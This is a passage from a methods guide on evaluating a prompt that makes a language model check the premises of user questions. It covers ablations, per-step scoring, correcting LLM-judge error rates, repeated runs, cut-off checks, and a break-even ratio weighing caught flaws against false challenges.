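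With the audit, the model disputes flawed questions 50 percentage points more often than when it answers directly. The unrelated instruction accounts for eight of those points, probably because the model writes more text before answering, so only the other 42 are evidence that checking premises helps.

Giving the model correct verdicts raises the catch rate by another 25 points and removes almost all the false challenges. The model's own lists and verdicts are therefore the main problem. But the model still fails to dispute 15% of the flawed questions when given the correct verdict, and a better checker wouldn't fix those failures.

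The human verdicts should use the same format as the model's, with no added explanation. If people write "false, because Martin Klaproth identified uranium in 1789" where the model would write only "false", the comparison measures the value of the added fact as well as the value of the correct verdict.

All four versions also need the same model, sources and length limit. In Wagner's pilot, answers to the prompt with the instruction could be up to 48 tokens long, twice the limit for the ordinary prompt, so the model had more room to correct a premise.

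### Scoring each step, then the answer

For each flawed question, the scorer should record whether the model listed the flawed premise, judged it correctly, reported the verdict to the user and changed the answer accordingly. Each rate should be a share of the cases that passed the step before. Suppose the model lists 80% of the flawed premises, judges 90% of those correctly, reports 90% of its correct verdicts and changes its answer in 85% of the cases it reports. The share that passes every step is

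0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55

If nothing else changed, perfect judging would raise this to 61% and perfect listing to 69%, so the writer should work on the listing instruction first. A model sometimes corrects a premise it never listed, and the scorer should count those cases separately. If the model lists a flawed premise and then approves it, the tests described earlier for confabulated agreement can help find the cause.

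For a sound question, the scorer should record how many true premises the audit rejected and whether the reply disputed any of them. The scorer should also check the final answer against a reference answer, since an audit could make the answer wrong without causing the reply to dispute a true premise.

For a flawed question, the scorer should also check that the correction is right. When every question came with Wagner's instruction, only 39% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to flawed questions contained an explicit objection with a correction that his automated check accepted.

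### Checking the automated judge

People can score a few hundred responses, but larger tests usually rely on a language model as the judge. The judge makes mistakes too, and they don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It works equally well for a judge that marks whether a reply disputes a premise. Let r be the share of replies that the judge marks as disputes, s the share of real disputes that it recognises, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unmarked. The corrected rate is

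(r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In one of the paper's examples, the judge correctly marks 90% of the replies that dispute the question (s) and correctly leaves unmarked 70% of those that don't (c). If this judge marks 30% of the replies to sound questions as challenges, the corrected rate of false challenges is zero, because it would wrongly mark 30% even if none of the replies disputed anything. To estimate s and c, people have to label some replies by hand. In this example, it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval less than ten points wide, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

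Using the same estimates of s and c for every version of the prompt can be risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from two judges put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the apparent gap to 21.8 and 33.0 points, because the judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers.

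Fiedler compared models, not prompts, so the distortion may be smaller when comparing versions of an audit. But an audited reply may discuss its premises even when it accepts all of them, and a judge could mistake that discussion for a dispute. People should therefore label some replies from every version and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version.

This is still necessary when the judge and people agree closely. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests that used raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was almost perfect. His software, evalstats, corrects for judge bias using human labels and reports no statistics with fewer than 15 test items or 15 labels. Fifteen is a minimum, and Lee and colleagues' example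 suggests that a precise estimate needs far more.

### Repeated runs

A model may dispute a premise on one run and accept it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of test questions. In one of its examples, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Their overall scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

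The figures may be different for premises, but the method takes little effort. The writer should test every version of the prompt on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Repeating the runs averages out variation in the model's replies, but it can't make up for too few questions, because a small set could be unusually easy or hard.

Ten runs of one question also don't count as ten questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set at random from the old one and recalculating the result. It draws each question together with all its paraphrases, because replies to paraphrases of one question tend to be alike. For a premise audit, the writer should draw whole matched pairs. The test should include at least 100 pairs if possible, because Arawjo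 found that intervals calculated by resampling are often unreliable on smaller samples.

The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model. A writer can do this by running the direct-answer version twice and treating the two runs as if they were different versions. If the analysis shows a clear difference between them, something is wrong with the scoring or the statistics.

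### Added tokens, delay and cut-off audits

An audit that adds 400 tokens to every reply adds 400,000 tokens per 1,000 questions. A gate that sends 35% of questions to the audit would reduce this to 140,000. The writer should also measure the delay, including for the slowest replies, because an average can hide a few very long waits. Shortening the audit may make it less robust. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the documentation for a set of automated checks on chatbots, describes its simpler example prompts as faster and its longer ones as more robust. It also warns that all of them are starting points and need further evaluation.

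NVIDIA's checks mostly look for harmful content rather than flawed premises, but they show what can happen when a check reaches its token limit. A reasoning model may use up the limit before it writes a visible verdict. The software then logs a warning and, by default, treats the empty result of an input or output check as unsafe and blocks the message. In that case, the fact-checking function returns a score of 0.0. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA advises setting one large enough for both the reasoning and the verdict.

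A premise check that is cut off can return an empty result. If the audit treats that result as a failed premise, it can falsely challenge a sound question. With 3% of checks cut off, there could be as many as 26 extra false challenges on 870 sound questions. Treating an empty result as a pass would instead let flawed premises through. Neither error reflects how well the model judges premises, so the test should count cut-off checks separately. The usual remedy is to raise the limit or shorten the audit. A system could also answer directly and record that the check didn't finish.

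Cut-off replies must also stay in the results. Wang and colleagues give a score of 0 to gibberish and to reasoning traces without a final answer, but they leave these zeros out of the averages in their main comparison. Leaving them out is reasonable for studying how models treat premises, but someone using the system would still get no answer.

### When the catches are worth the false challenges

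Let p be the base rate, h the catch rate and f the false-challenge rate. Let B be the value of a catch and C the cost of a false challenge. If the model challenges nothing without the audit, the average gain per question is

phB − (1 − p)fC

The audit pays when this is positive, which means that

B / C > (1 − p)f / (ph)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, the number of false challenges that one catch must outweigh for the audit to do more good than harm.

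The table applies this to 1,000 questions, using the rates Wagner measured for Llama-3.1-8B when he added the instruction to every question and when he added it only to questions selected by a probe.

| Base rate | Check | Flaws caught | False challenges | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Every question (74% and 57%) | 96 | 496 | 5.2 |
| 13% | Probe gate (42% and 14%) | 55 | 122 | 2.2 |
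| 50% | Every question (74% and 57%) | 370 | 285 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Probe gate (42% and 14%) | 210 | 70 | 0.3 |

Suppose catching a false premise does only as much good as a false challenge does harm. Both checks would then do more good than harm if 50% of questions had a false premise, but neither would if only 13% did. A test on a balanced set of questions can therefore make an audit look worthwhile when it would do more harm than good in ordinary use.

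The inputs come from different datasets, so these numbers are an example and not a forecast. The 13% is Wang and colleagues' estimate for conversations with ChatGPT, while the challenge rates come from Reddit questions in CREPE. The same model might be better or worse at recognising the flawed premises in ChatGPT conversations.

The ratios compare each check with no check, so the writer also has to compare the two checks with each other. At a 13% base rate, checking every question raises about nine more false challenges than the gate for each extra flaw it catches. Neither check is worth using if catching a flaw justifies fewer than 2.2 false challenges. The gate is better if it justifies between 2.2 and 9, and checking every question is better if it justifies more than 9.

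If the model already disputes some premises without an audit, h and f should be the increases over a direct answer. On CREPE, PreWoMe raised Gemini 3 Flash's catch rate from 71% to 72% and its false-challenge rate from 0% to 2%. At a 13% base rate, a catch would have to be worth about 13 false challenges for the audit to be worthwhile. That figure is very rough because the changes are so small, but it shows how little an audit can add when direct answers are already good.

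A stricter definition of a catch also raises the ratio. If a catch requires an explicit and correct objection, which 39% of flawed questions received, the ratio for checking every question at a 13% base rate rises from 5.2 to 9.8.

Tokens and delay usually matter less, unless the delay causes a large loss. If processing adds a loss of K per question, the ratio rises by K / (phC). It would rise from 5.2 to 5.3 if K were 1% of the loss from a false challenge, and to 6.2 if K were 10%.

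All these rates come from samples, so the ratios are uncertain. For a rate r measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Wagner measured the 57% on 120 sound questions, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 66%, and the break-even ratio between 4.3 and 6.0. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 380 sound questions.

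The base rate matters even more here. The ratio for checking every question would be 8.9 at a base rate of 8% and 2.9 at 21%, the two ends of the plausible range. Someone with time to label a few hundred more items should probably start with real requests.

### When to change, restrict or drop the audit

If correct verdicts would make the audit much better, it needs changing. If the model lists the right premises but misjudges them, it needs a better source or checker, and rewording the list won't help much. If it rejects true premises because it can't verify them, the writer can add an "unknown" label and test the audit again. If the model correctly rejects the premise that Curie discovered uranium but still gives a date for the discovery, the problem is in the instruction for the final answer.

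An audit that doesn't pay overall may still pay for some questions. Suppose the organisation decides that a catch is worth R false challenges. Rearranging the break-even rule shows that the audit pays only where the base rate is above

f / (f + hR)

If R is 3, running Llama's check on every question is worthwhile when more than about 20% of questions are flawed, while the gated check is worthwhile above 10%. A medical service might use the audit for questions about treatments but not for questions about opening hours. It would have to measure h and f separately for the treatment questions, because both rates can vary greatly by subject. It should also confirm the result on new questions, since the best of several groups may have done well by luck.

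There is good reason to drop the audit if the unrelated instruction works just as well, or if the direct answer already catches most of the flaws and the audit mainly adds false challenges. The audit should also be dropped if even the lowest plausible break-even ratio is above what a catch is worth.

These decisions need to be tested again whenever the model or the prompt changes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the usefulness of having a model verify its own answers depends on the task, the model family, the wording of the prompt and the method it is compared with. The new test should start with the direct answer, because a better model may no longer need the audit.
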